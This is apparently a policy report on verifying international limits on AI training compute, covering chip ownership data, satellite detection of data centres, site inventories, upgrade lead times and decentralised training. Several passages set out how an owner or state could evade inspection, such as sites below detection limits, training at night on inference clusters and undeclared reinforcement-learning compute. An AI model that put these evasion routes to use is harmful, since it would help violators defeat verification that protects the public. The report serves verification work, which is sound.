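Chip sales can be used to estimate how many chips each company owns, but not how many are in each building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' reported revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Makers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. The figures leave out makers' unsold stock, and the estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. The figures also count chips by owner, not user, so chips that OpenAI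 rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's.

### How much outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which outsiders had traced 15.7 million to owners and located about 15%. These are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. An inspector who counted physical chips would get a different number.

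The 15% figure comes from a 2025 edition of Epoch AI's database and is now out of date. The database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026 and 45% by 6 November, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78% for the November figure. At the end of November it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

Most of the increase reveals little about small sites, because Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will have about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and mainly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later. The power threshold is lower outside the United States. A building that will never hold more than 10,000 H100s is far below 100 MW. Ownership is easier to trace than location because five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, but an inspector can't tell from a company's total which building to visit.

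Small sites are also hard to detect by satellite alone. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, based on one test of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

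Cooling needs are a physical reason to expect some such limit. At around 10 MW, a data centre needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW it can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

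As chips improve, more computing power can also fit below a detection limit set in megawatts. Ten megawatts of IT power can run about 6,900 H100s. The same power would run the equivalent of 11,800 H100s at Colossus 2's computing power per megawatt, and 22,900 at the level projected for Omaha in 2028. At 40% utilisation, 22,900 H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 13 days. If detection doesn't improve, a compute limit that can be enforced by satellite today will become too low to enforce that way within a few years, because facilities too small to detect will be able to exceed it.

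### A completed inventory

The form below describes an invented site whose owner has 10,000 H100s installed, can obtain 90,000 more, and has 150 MW connected. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2, four servers per rack, and cooling equipment that must remove 10% more heat than the computing hardware produces.

| Item | Finding | H100s it supports | Evidence and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, or 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10,000 | Serial numbers; 300 chips idle on the day, counted as installed |
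| Chips stored or on order | 10,000 in a warehouse, 80,000 on order | 100,000 with those installed | Warehouse count and contracts; the owner could switch the order to a newer model |
| Power connected | 150 MW | 86,000 | Substation rating; the present peak load is only about 17 MW |
| Power contracted | 150 MW | 86,000 | Supply contract; no increase agreed |
| Backup and on-site generation | Ten diesel generators of 2.5 MW each | 14,000 without the grid | Air quality permit, which restricts running hours |
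| Cooling | Air-cooled chillers, 32 MW | 20,000 | Nameplates; less on hot days, and no liquid cooling |
| Rack space | 3,200 positions, 313 in use | 102,000 | Floor plan; only 626 positions have power and cooling |
| Floor loading | Enough for H100 racks | No further limit | Structural drawings; heavier racks need a new check |
| Switches and cabling | Ports for 12,000 chips | 12,000 in one cluster | Port count; three layers of 64-port switches |
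| Staff | 40 technicians | Affects speed, not the total | Payroll; contractors not included |

The network is the tightest limit after the chips themselves. The owner could add 2,000 chips from the warehouse to the cluster with the equipment already there. The site could cool the other 8,000 as well, but without more switches they could only work separately, for example on inference. An outsider who estimated the number of chips from the site's chillers would get 20,000 H100s, twice the number installed.

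If the owner added more cooling and switches and extended power and cooling to the empty rack positions, the site could grow to 86,000 H100s before it ran out of grid power. That is 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just below the old American reporting limit of 10²⁰. The last 14,000 chips could run at full power only if the owner kept all ten diesel generators on. If the owner instead switched the order to chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 and fitted the cooling they need, the same 150 MW would support about 148,000 H100-equivalents, well above the limit.

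## How long an upgrade takes

The invented site in the previous section could grow from 10,000 H100s to 86,000, but its inventory doesn't show whether that would take one month or two years. That depends on what the owner still has to order and how long each item takes to arrive. These *lead times* range from weeks for some parts to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands. Many of the waits overlap, so an assessor can't just add them up.

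### Chips, memory and network equipment

The wait for AI chips depends on the market. Analysts at the bank UBS put it at eight to eleven months for an H100 in late 2023, but only three to four months by February 2024. Making a chip from a blank silicon wafer and packaging it with its memory takes roughly four months. A buyer can rarely get a large order much faster than that unless the maker has stock or another customer gives up a place in the queue.

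Memory has been in short supply too. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all the memory chips it would produce in 2026. Micron said in December that it had sold its high-bandwidth memory for 2026. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory chips would rise by 55–60% in one quarter. New factories take years to build, and Micron did not expect the first output from its plant in Idaho until mid-2027.

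A shortage affects some buyers much more than others. A company that signed a contract in 2025 may get its chips on schedule while a newcomer waits a year, so an assessor learns more from the owner's contracts than from an average lead time.

Once the chips exist, a manufacturer builds them into servers and tests them, which usually takes weeks. Network switches and optical links have their own lead times. Suppliers publish few of these, so an assessor has to ask for quotations. Four months is a reasonable assumption for a large order of switches.

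In commercial projects the chips normally arrive last, because companies don't want such expensive equipment sitting in a warehouse. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment accounts for about 80% of a data centre's capital cost. An owner who planned to break an agreement might accept the loss and buy chips early, which would remove one of the longest waits.

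### Transformers, turbines and the grid

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the wait for the large transformers in a site's substation averages more than two years in North America and can reach five, whereas before the pandemic it was one year. Factories make each transformer to order. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* puts the wait at two to four years. The wait for switchgear, the equipment that connects, disconnects and protects electrical circuits, is often about a year.

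The grid connection can take even longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list queues of one to three years for the United States as a whole, up to seven years in Germany and Northern Virginia, and up to ten in the Netherlands. The sources disagree about some places. Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the average, not the maximum, for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia. Archdesk's *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026* cites an estimate of eight years for London, while the Carnegie figure for the United Kingdom is five to seven.

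Some of the wait depends on which projects get priority, and developers can pay to shorten it. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, from the investor newsletter Ambition Capital, describes a regulatory filing according to which the developer QTS paid $55.1 million to bring a project forward by four months.

Many owners avoid the queue by generating power on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that buying the equipment usually takes one to two years in the United States. Turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold its output through 2028. Smaller turbines are available sooner. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, take three to four months but cost considerably more.

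These waits matter far less for a building that already has a large grid connection. A closed factory, or a hall whose tenant has left, may have the transformers and the grid contract that a new site would spend years waiting for. SoftBank's planned data centre for OpenAI at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a Foxconn plant's substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### Construction, cooling and testing

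After builders finish the roof, they still have to install power distribution, cooling, racks and cables. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation when it has no better evidence, and allows more time if images show that the cooling or power equipment is missing. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the whole process at gigawatt-scale sites.

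Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time from project approval to first operation for a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. The average of their grid and on-site power scenarios is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The estimates exclude the search for a site and most early permits. They also end when the first chips run, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume another year before all 100 MW is in use.

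The American figures are based on 20 projects in Epoch AI's database. Sites with on-site power took an average of 13 months, and sites on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues had grown and the database may favour unusually fast projects. They are less confident in their estimates for other countries, where they had fewer cases.

The starting date can change such figures a great deal. The company Colt took six years to open a data centre in Mumbai after buying the land, according to the report, but the report's appendix gives roughly three and a half years for a Colt project in the same city, counting from an announcement or the start of construction.

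Switching to liquid cooling requires installing pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. At a site already in use, the owner may also have to shut chips down. When SpaceXAI, then called xAI, replaced chillers at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis in September 2025, the capacity in use fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. It had recovered by 7 November, 51 days later. An owner in a hurry might therefore put new chips in a separate hall and leave the old cooling alone.

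The last step is testing. Engineers run each server under full load to find faulty parts, check the links, and then try jobs on larger and larger groups of chips. Even a tested cluster breaks down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers save their progress regularly so that they lose only minutes or hours of work when something fails. A new cluster can therefore do useful work before it is fully reliable, and the owner can start training on the tested part while technicians finish the rest.

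### Which steps have to wait

Chips, power equipment and cooling can all be on order while builders put up the walls. Installation has to wait for all of them. A simple estimate is therefore:

time to first training = longest of (power, building and cooling, chips and switches) + installation + testing

Suppose power takes 24 months, the building and its cooling take 14, chips take 6, and installation and testing then take 2 months together. The cluster starts after 26 months. Getting the chips in 1 month instead of 6 would save no time. Finding a site with power already connected would save 10 months, because the building would then be the longest wait.

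The site from the previous section already has 150 MW connected, a warehouse with 10,000 H100s and 80,000 more on order. If switches take four months, new cooling and rack power take nine, and the ordered chips arrive within that time, the owner could expand in three stages:

| Stage | H100s added | What the owner waits for | Time from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the free network ports | 2,000 | Installation and testing only | 3 weeks |
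| Use the rest of the cooling | 8,000 | Switches | 5 months |
| Use the rest of the grid connection | 66,000 | Chillers, pipes and rack power | 11 months |

The 8,000 chips in the middle row are already in the warehouse. If the owner had also stored switches, the chips could be in use for training in about a month. An inspector who counts only spare chips would miss the effect of the stored switches. The inventory should also include less expensive parts that take a long time to replace.

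### Colossus

The best-known fast project is Colossus 1, which xAI built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company built it in 122 days and then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92. Epoch AI dates the same project as follows:

| Date | Stage | Days since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Construction starts | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 109 |
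| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 131 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 H100-equivalents | 299 |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 H100-equivalents | 454 |

The two accounts of the first 100,000 chips nearly agree. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Elon Musk, who runs the company, announced on 2 September that the cluster had come online after 122 days. Counting back from the announcement gives a start date of 3 May, nine days after the first construction that Epoch AI identified. BOND, an investment firm, dates the first job across all four halls to 30 August.

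xAI's figure of 92 days for the doubling is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's dates for 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs, which are 168 days apart. xAI's page also says that the whole build took 276 days, 62 more than the sum of 122 and 92, so the 92 days probably cover the installation of the second half and leave out about two months between the phases. If construction began on 3 May, 276 days later was 3 February 2025, two weeks before Epoch AI's date for 200,000. But xAI was already working on the expansion before the end of October, when NVIDIA described it as under way, so an assessor should use about five months as the time it took to double the cluster.

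Nvidia also says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked* presents this as the time needed to set up the entire supercomputer, compared with a usual four years. The 19 days cover only the last stage, in a building that workers had already prepared, and the first training job may have used a small part of the cluster. Still, racks can fill very quickly with enough staff and everything else in place. Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI brought 75,000 chips into use in the 22 days after 11 August, or about 3,400 a day.

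Preparation had also begun earlier than the company's count suggests. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, from the newsletter Infrastructure Research, says that a company called Phoenix LLC bought the factory in December 2023, almost nine months before the first 100,000 chips were running. Fortune reported that xAI chose the site only in June 2024, but construction had started by then. Fortune also said that chips already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies, gave xAI a head start.

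Power came from temporary generators. The site opened in July 2024 with 8 MW of grid power, which the local utility raised to 50 MW over the summer. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that 100,000 chips needed about 155 MW, so the grid could have run roughly a third of them. In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the utility, approved 150 MW on condition that xAI cut its use at peak demand, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's* (2024). Fortune (2025) found that this power was still not connected in January. It arrived through a new substation on 1 May 2025, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The chips had started work eight months earlier, so an estimate based on the utility's schedule would have been wrong by that much.

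xAI repeated the approach at Colossus 2, which also began with an existing building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the site reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 for large clusters built by others. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has cooling for 200 MW in place about six months after land clearing began in February 2025, but the gas turbines were not yet fully connected. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by 19 October, after 233 days. The company put its turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Scientific American reports that the grid could not supply enough electricity in time.

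### Converted cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin mines attract AI companies because they have large grid connections that a new site might spend years waiting for. Cryptonewz (2025) claims that miners can convert a facility in less than a year. The dated cases only partly support that claim.

| Site | Power | Start | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | About 260 MW planned | December 2024 | 7,800 H100-equivalents by the end of May 2025, 40,000 by the end of December and 130,000 by late February 2026 |
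| Lake Mariner, New York | More than 360 MW planned | October 2024 | 20,000 by October 2025, 72,000 by the end of March 2026 |
| Helios, Texas | 133 MW in the first phase | May 2025 | None running in early April 2026; 160,000 projected for the end of June |
| Bitfarms site, Washington state | 18 MW | November 2025 (announced) | Completion planned for December 2026 |
| Pecos, Texas | 300 MW from mining, up to 1,500 MW planned | 2026 | First capacity planned for early 2027 |

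Denton had its first chips after 167 days but took more than a year to reach 40,000, and Lake Mariner took a year to reach 20,000. The dates and chip numbers for both sites, and for Helios, come from Epoch AI. Much of the AI equipment at such sites goes into new buildings beside or in place of the mining sheds, so "conversion" can mean little more than reusing the land and the power connection. The miner Core Scientific is moving 300 MW at Pecos to AI. crypto.news' *Core Scientific shifts Bitcoin mining site toward 1.5GW AI data center plan* describes foundations for a new data hall there, and CMC Crypto News' *Core Scientific Converts Bitcoin Mine Into 1.5GW AI Hub* gives a target of early 2027.

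Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that the company would convert its site in Washington state and give up mining over two years. Bitfarms put the contract for building materials and equipment at $128 million, or about $7 million per megawatt. Helios is more expensive, with a $1.4 billion construction loan for its first phase. Cryptonewz puts the cost of a mine without its computers at $0.3–0.8 million per megawatt, so an owner who converts one has to pay for most of a new data centre. TechRadar's *Is AI more appealing than crypto now?* reports a $300 million loan for Bitfarms' 350 MW project at Panther Creek, Pennsylvania. At these costs, the loan could cover only a small part of the project.

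Bitcoin mines are cheap because mining is simple. Each machine guesses at a numerical puzzle independently, needs only a slow internet link and can stop at any moment without affecting the others. Owners cool the machines with fans and often have no batteries or diesel generators. As Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* explains, many miners also have contracts that pay them to switch off when the grid is short of power.

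A bitcoin mine needs a completely new network to run an AI cluster. Enki AI's *Core Scientific AI Pivot, $1.2 B Core Weave Deal* describes the move from low-density air cooling to high-density liquid cooling as a major engineering problem. A conversion may also use little of the mine's old capacity at first. The miner HIVE plans to convert a 32 MW mine at Boden, Sweden, and Miller (2026), in *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden*, puts the target at about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs. Even at 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, these would use only 5 MW.

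Backup power is the easiest of these items to leave out. Commercial customers expect uninterrupted service, but a training job can save its progress and resume after a power cut. A violator could accept some interruptions to start earlier. xAI's power agreement, after all, required it to reduce demand at peak times.

### Ordinary data centres

An ordinary data centre has most of what a mine lacks, including backup generators, batteries and fast external network connections. Its main weakness is the low power supply to each rack. Suppose a hall has 1,000 rack positions with 8 kilowatts each, less than a single DGX H100 server can draw. If technicians gave each server the power of two positions, the hall could hold 500 servers, or 4,000 H100s. To fit more, the owner would have to rewire the hall and probably replace the cooling.

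The chips also need a new network, because the switches in an ordinary hall are far too slow for large training runs. And the hall is usually full, so a commercial owner has to move the existing customers out or wait for their contracts to end, which can take longer than the engineering.

Owners seldom publish dates for such conversions, so estimates are less certain than for mines. Some companies have chosen to build from scratch instead. In December 2022 Meta cancelled two planned buildings at its site in Odense, Denmark, because it wanted to move to a new design for AI. Conversion is more attractive for a small cluster. An owner who already had the chips and switches could install a few thousand air-cooled H100s in an existing hall within months.

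### A state in a hurry

A government could beat the commercial record that Colossus set. It could take chips from another data centre and transformers from another project instead of joining the queue, and it could cut off an aluminium smelter and give its electricity to the cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI first, and that the Chinese government can override local opposition. Even in the United States, permits can be quick. The operator of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, applied on 11 January 2025 to run ten gas turbines and had approval on 22 January. The first 147 MW there was operating 13 months after the project began.

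A government may also be willing to pay more for speed. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW site $543 million, or about $1.5 million a day. A company has no commercial reason to spend more than that to save a day, but a state that hoped to gain a decisive military advantage might spend many times as much. It could also do most of the work before it broke any rule, by building halls with good cooling for civilian customers and keeping spare parts nearby. The upgrade itself might then take little more than the 19 days Nvidia gives for Colossus.

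However urgent an upgrade is, a country that can't make or buy enough chips has to wait for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power, and that it has more than enough electricity and land for all of them. China would therefore probably wait longest for chips, while American companies more often wait for power. Secrecy would also slow a state down, because hiring thousands of contractors openly or running rows of gas turbines would attract attention.

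Most projects are also much slower than Colossus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it unrepresentative because xAI used mobile generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Records of completed sites also leave out those that never opened. According to Archdesk, companies planned to complete roughly 16 gigawatts in 2026, but only about 5 were under construction when the research group Sightline Climate checked. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* puts announcements for 2026 at over 30 gigawatts, with about 10 likely to be finished. Both sets of figures come from company blogs, but the proportions are similar. An assessor who applied xAI's times to every announced project would greatly overestimate how much computing power will exist next year.

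### Times for four starting points

The estimates below are of the time until the first 10,000 H100-equivalents start training. Running them takes about 20 MW, including cooling. A larger cluster would usually take longer to get started. The estimates are judgements based on the cases above. The low figures assume that the owner already has the chips and most of the other equipment, and that permits cause no delay. The central figures assume that the company places its orders after deciding to expand. The high figures assume a shortage or a long wait for power.

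For spare racks, the low figure is based on Nvidia's 19 days. The central and high figures add a month of installation and testing to waits of four and eleven months for chips. The low figure for an empty hall is slightly below the 109 days that xAI needed for its first 25,000 chips, because xAI also had to find power. For a mine, the low and central figures come from Denton and Lake Mariner, and the high figure allows for the Bitfarms project finishing five months late.

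For bare land, the low figure combines four months to construct a small building with Epoch AI's 150 days to fit it out, and assumes power from fuel cells. The central and high figures are the Carnegie averages for the United States and Germany, which exclude early planning. These averages are for a 100 MW project, so a small site might be quicker, but a site at the back of the queue for a grid connection could take far longer than the highest figure here.

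| Starting point | Low | Central | High | Longest wait in the central case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare racks in a working site, with power, cooling and network ports | 3 weeks | 5 months | 12 months | Chips |
| Empty hall with power connected | 3 months | 8 months | 15 months | Cooling and fitting out |
| Converted mine | 5 months | 12 months | 18 months | New halls, cooling and network |
| Bare land | 9 months | 24 months | 42 months | Power |

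## Turning inference clusters to training and joining separate sites

Most of the delays in the previous section come from waiting for chips, power or buildings. A company that already runs thousands of chips for its customers has all three, and so does a company with several smaller sites that could work on one model. Both could do far more training than they do today without ordering more chips. They are limited mainly by the speed of the links between their chips.

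### What training and inference need from the chips

Training and inference rely on the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers. In inference, the chips pass each *token* (a word or part of a word) through the model once. Training adds a second pass in reverse, which calculates how to change each parameter. The reverse pass takes twice as much computation as the first, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so training needs about three times as many operations per token as inference.

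Training also needs more memory. Chips answering a question hold the model's parameters and a record of the conversation so far, while chips training a model also keep running averages of past changes to each parameter. In the system a Google team describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a group of chips joining a run must first copy three numbers for every parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Storing three numbers per parameter at the same precision would take about 2.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of four DGX H100 servers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has more than thirty times that much memory, so memory seldom prevents a large cluster from training.

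During inference, a chip has to reread the model's parameters for every new token, and it sits idle much of the time while they load. An assessor who measured how much arithmetic a cluster does while serving customers would therefore underestimate how much it could do in training. Multiplying the cluster's theoretical rate by a typical utilisation for training gives a better estimate.

Training and inference differ most in the links they need. A large training run uses many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips. Each group works through its share of the data and produces a small change for every parameter. The groups have to average these changes before the next step, because otherwise the copies would diverge. So every few seconds, each group sends and receives a set of numbers as large as the model, whereas a chatbot sends out only text.

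In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compare the data that groups of 128 H100s would have to transfer for training and inference with Llama 3.1. A training step takes 6.2 seconds, and in that time each group has to send 810 gigabytes and receive as much, which is 131 gigabytes per second each way. For inference, they assume that 128 chips can read 40,000 tokens per second. The model knows 128,000 different tokens, so each can be identified with 17 bits, and the text comes to 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much data between groups. The inference figure is extrapolated from 16 chips, and images or video would raise it, but even if it were a hundred times too low, training would still need about 15,000 times as much.

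An owner can therefore serve customers well from a site with poor links. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, describes inference sites as smaller and more scattered than training campuses. In one future it considers, fast answers matter most and inference moves to thousands of small sites near users, few of which would have links suited to ordinary training. In the other, access to large stores of data matters more and inference stays beside the training campuses, where an owner could switch it to training much more easily.

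The paper also puts inference at less than half of the energy that AI computing uses today, though it predicts that inference will overtake training. Inference accounted for more than half in the older company figures in the opening section, which cover all kinds of machine learning, so an assessor should ask each owner for the current share.

### How long the changeover takes

To turn an inference cluster to training, the owner first frees the chips by moving customers to other sites or cutting them off. Scheduling software assigns the chips to the new job, and engineers load the training program, the data and a new or partly trained model. They also have to test the network under full load, because inference may never have used enough of it to reveal a faulty link. If fast links connect chips only within small groups, technicians may need to add switches and cables.

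No company appears to have published a measured time for this whole process. The nearest evidence is the Google team's experiment with adding chips during a training run. The researchers trained a model of 2 billion parameters on four groups of chips and added up to twelve more groups for part of the run, to imitate chips that fall idle at night. With all twelve, the run took 62% of its normal time, compared with a best possible 50%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%, and smaller additions made ordinary training slower than adding none, because the whole run had to wait while the new chips copied the model.

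At 10 gigabits per second, copying the 2.4 terabytes for a model like Llama 3.1 would take 32 minutes. But Google's chips already had the right software and network, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long an owner would need to prepare a cluster that had only served customers.

The estimates below are judgements, to use until somebody times a real changeover:

| Starting point | Low | Central | High |
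|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cluster with a full training network | 1 day | 10 days | 4 weeks |
| Fast links only within small groups, spare switches in store | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| Fast links only within small groups, switches still to order | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The low figure in the top row is for an owner who has trained on the cluster before, and the high figure allows time for moving customers and repairing links. The middle row assumes that rewiring a working hall takes at least most of the 19 days that Nvidia says it took to set up Colossus. The bottom row adds a wait for switches, which is four months in the central case.

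An owner may be able to train a model without dropping any inference customers, because demand for AI assistants falls at night. Suppose half the chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s are free for eight hours every night, which provides 40,000 chip-hours a night. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 7 million chip-hours, so the owner could finish it in about 175 nights, and anyone who checked the cluster at midday would see only inference.

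### When inference is part of training

*Reinforcement learning*, an increasingly important form of training, consists largely of inference. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training method changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI explains that generating the attempts takes more chip time than the reverse pass because the chips keep waiting for data from memory. Developers often let the chips that generate attempts use a version of the model that is two to five steps out of date, so that those chips don't have to wait for the latest one.

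The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, starting from an existing model of 32 billion parameters. It collected attempts over the internet from more than 800 machines, which together used four times as much computation as the machines that updated the parameters. An inspector who counted only the updating machines as training would have found a fifth of the total computation.

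The machines that write attempts send back text and occasionally receive a new copy of the model. At 16 bits, a copy with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second. Almost any inference cluster could do this work without new cables. Reinforcement learning improves a model that someone has already trained, so it can't replace the first long training run, but it can make the model considerably more capable. A rule based on total training compute therefore has to specify whether the compute used for attempts counts. If it doesn't, a developer who divided compute between attempts and training as INTELLECT-2 did could use five times the declared amount.

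Chips designed for inference could also write attempts. Whether they could do the rest of the training depends on their design, because they may have less memory, slower links or arithmetic units that work only at low precision. Developers can get round a small memory by dividing one copy of the model among more chips. Pluralis Research trained a model of 8 billion parameters by splitting its layers between machines and compressing the data that passed between them by up to a hundredfold. Low precision is probably harder to overcome, because training adds up many tiny changes, and coarse rounding can wipe them out.

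Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that still need development. Until such chips exist, an assessor has reason to treat a chip sold for inference as able to train, though at a reduced rate. The owner or manufacturer could measure that rate by running a short training job on a few hundred of the chips.

### Training over slower links

Separate sites face the same problem as badly linked groups of chips in one hall, which is the amount of data that must move between them. Distance itself matters little, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five milliseconds.

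Researchers reduce it by letting each site work alone for longer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, came from a Google DeepMind group in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for a set number of steps, for instance 100. It then reports how far its parameters have moved. A coordinator takes the average over all *M* sites:

average change = (1/*M*) × sum over sites of (old parameters − site's new parameters)

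The coordinator uses the average to update the old parameters and sends the result to every site, and then the next round begins. The sites now exchange data a hundredth as often. They can manage with even less bandwidth by rounding the changes to 4 bits instead of 16, sending only the largest changes, or sending the model in pieces while the chips keep computing.

If the chips stop during each exchange, the share of time they spend computing is:

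computing time ÷ (computing time + data ÷ link speed)

Take sites that train a model of 405 billion parameters at 6.2 seconds a step. One full set of changes is 6.5 trillion bits at 16-bit precision, which a link of 10 gigabits per second carries in 648 seconds. The table shows the resulting share of time spent computing:

| Link speed | Exchange every step, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 4 bits |
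|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.1% | 9% | 28% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1% | 49% | 79% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 9% | 91% | 97% |

A link that is too slow for ordinary training can therefore work quite well with the newer methods. Exchanging data while the chips compute would raise most of these figures further. The Google team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model and found that keeping the chips busy 90% of the time took 104 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 1.7 with the team's own method.

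Exchanging less often keeps the chips busier but tends to make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measures this trade-off on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, with eight participants and links of 100 megabits per second. With an exchange every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time and the model reached a perplexity of 18.65 (lower is better). With an exchange every 500 steps, they were busy 74% of the time and perplexity rose to 22.67. With an exchange every 1,000 steps, they were busy 85% of the time and perplexity rose to 28.17.

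Training across more sites also reduces model quality. Epoch AI estimates from earlier measurements that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. In newer Google results, however, models of up to 9 billion parameters trained across eight groups scored about as well as models from ordinary training. Assuming that eight sites effectively lose a third of their training compute is therefore cautious, and there may be no loss.

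This loss does not lower the number of operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP across eight sites still breaks a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, though Epoch AI estimates that the model might be only as good as one trained with 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site.

### The largest public results

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is the largest model known to have been trained over the open internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run open to anyone with enough computing power. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates to the model over links limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

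The participants managed this by sending only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits, and saving the remainder for later rounds. In a Google test that didn't save the remainder, rounding to 4 bits did almost no harm but rounding to 2 bits made the model far worse, so saving it may be what makes the heavier compression workable.

| Run | Model size | Chips and places | Links | Efficiency |
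|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Nvidia test, 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centres about 1,000 km apart | Between data centres | Reportedly over 96% of one-site speed |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, at least 8 B200s each | Internet, 110–500 Mbit/s | Computing 94.5% of the time |
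| Google test, 2026 | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | Between data centres, none added for the test | About one-site speed |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This was slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data, but Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. Llama 2 also dates from 2023.

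These runs are still small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold. xAI's Grok 4 took roughly a thousand times as much, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI found that the largest runs over the internet had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the frontier. At those rates they would catch up in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because the organisers would have to recruit so many chips. At its peak rate, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would take 100 days to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

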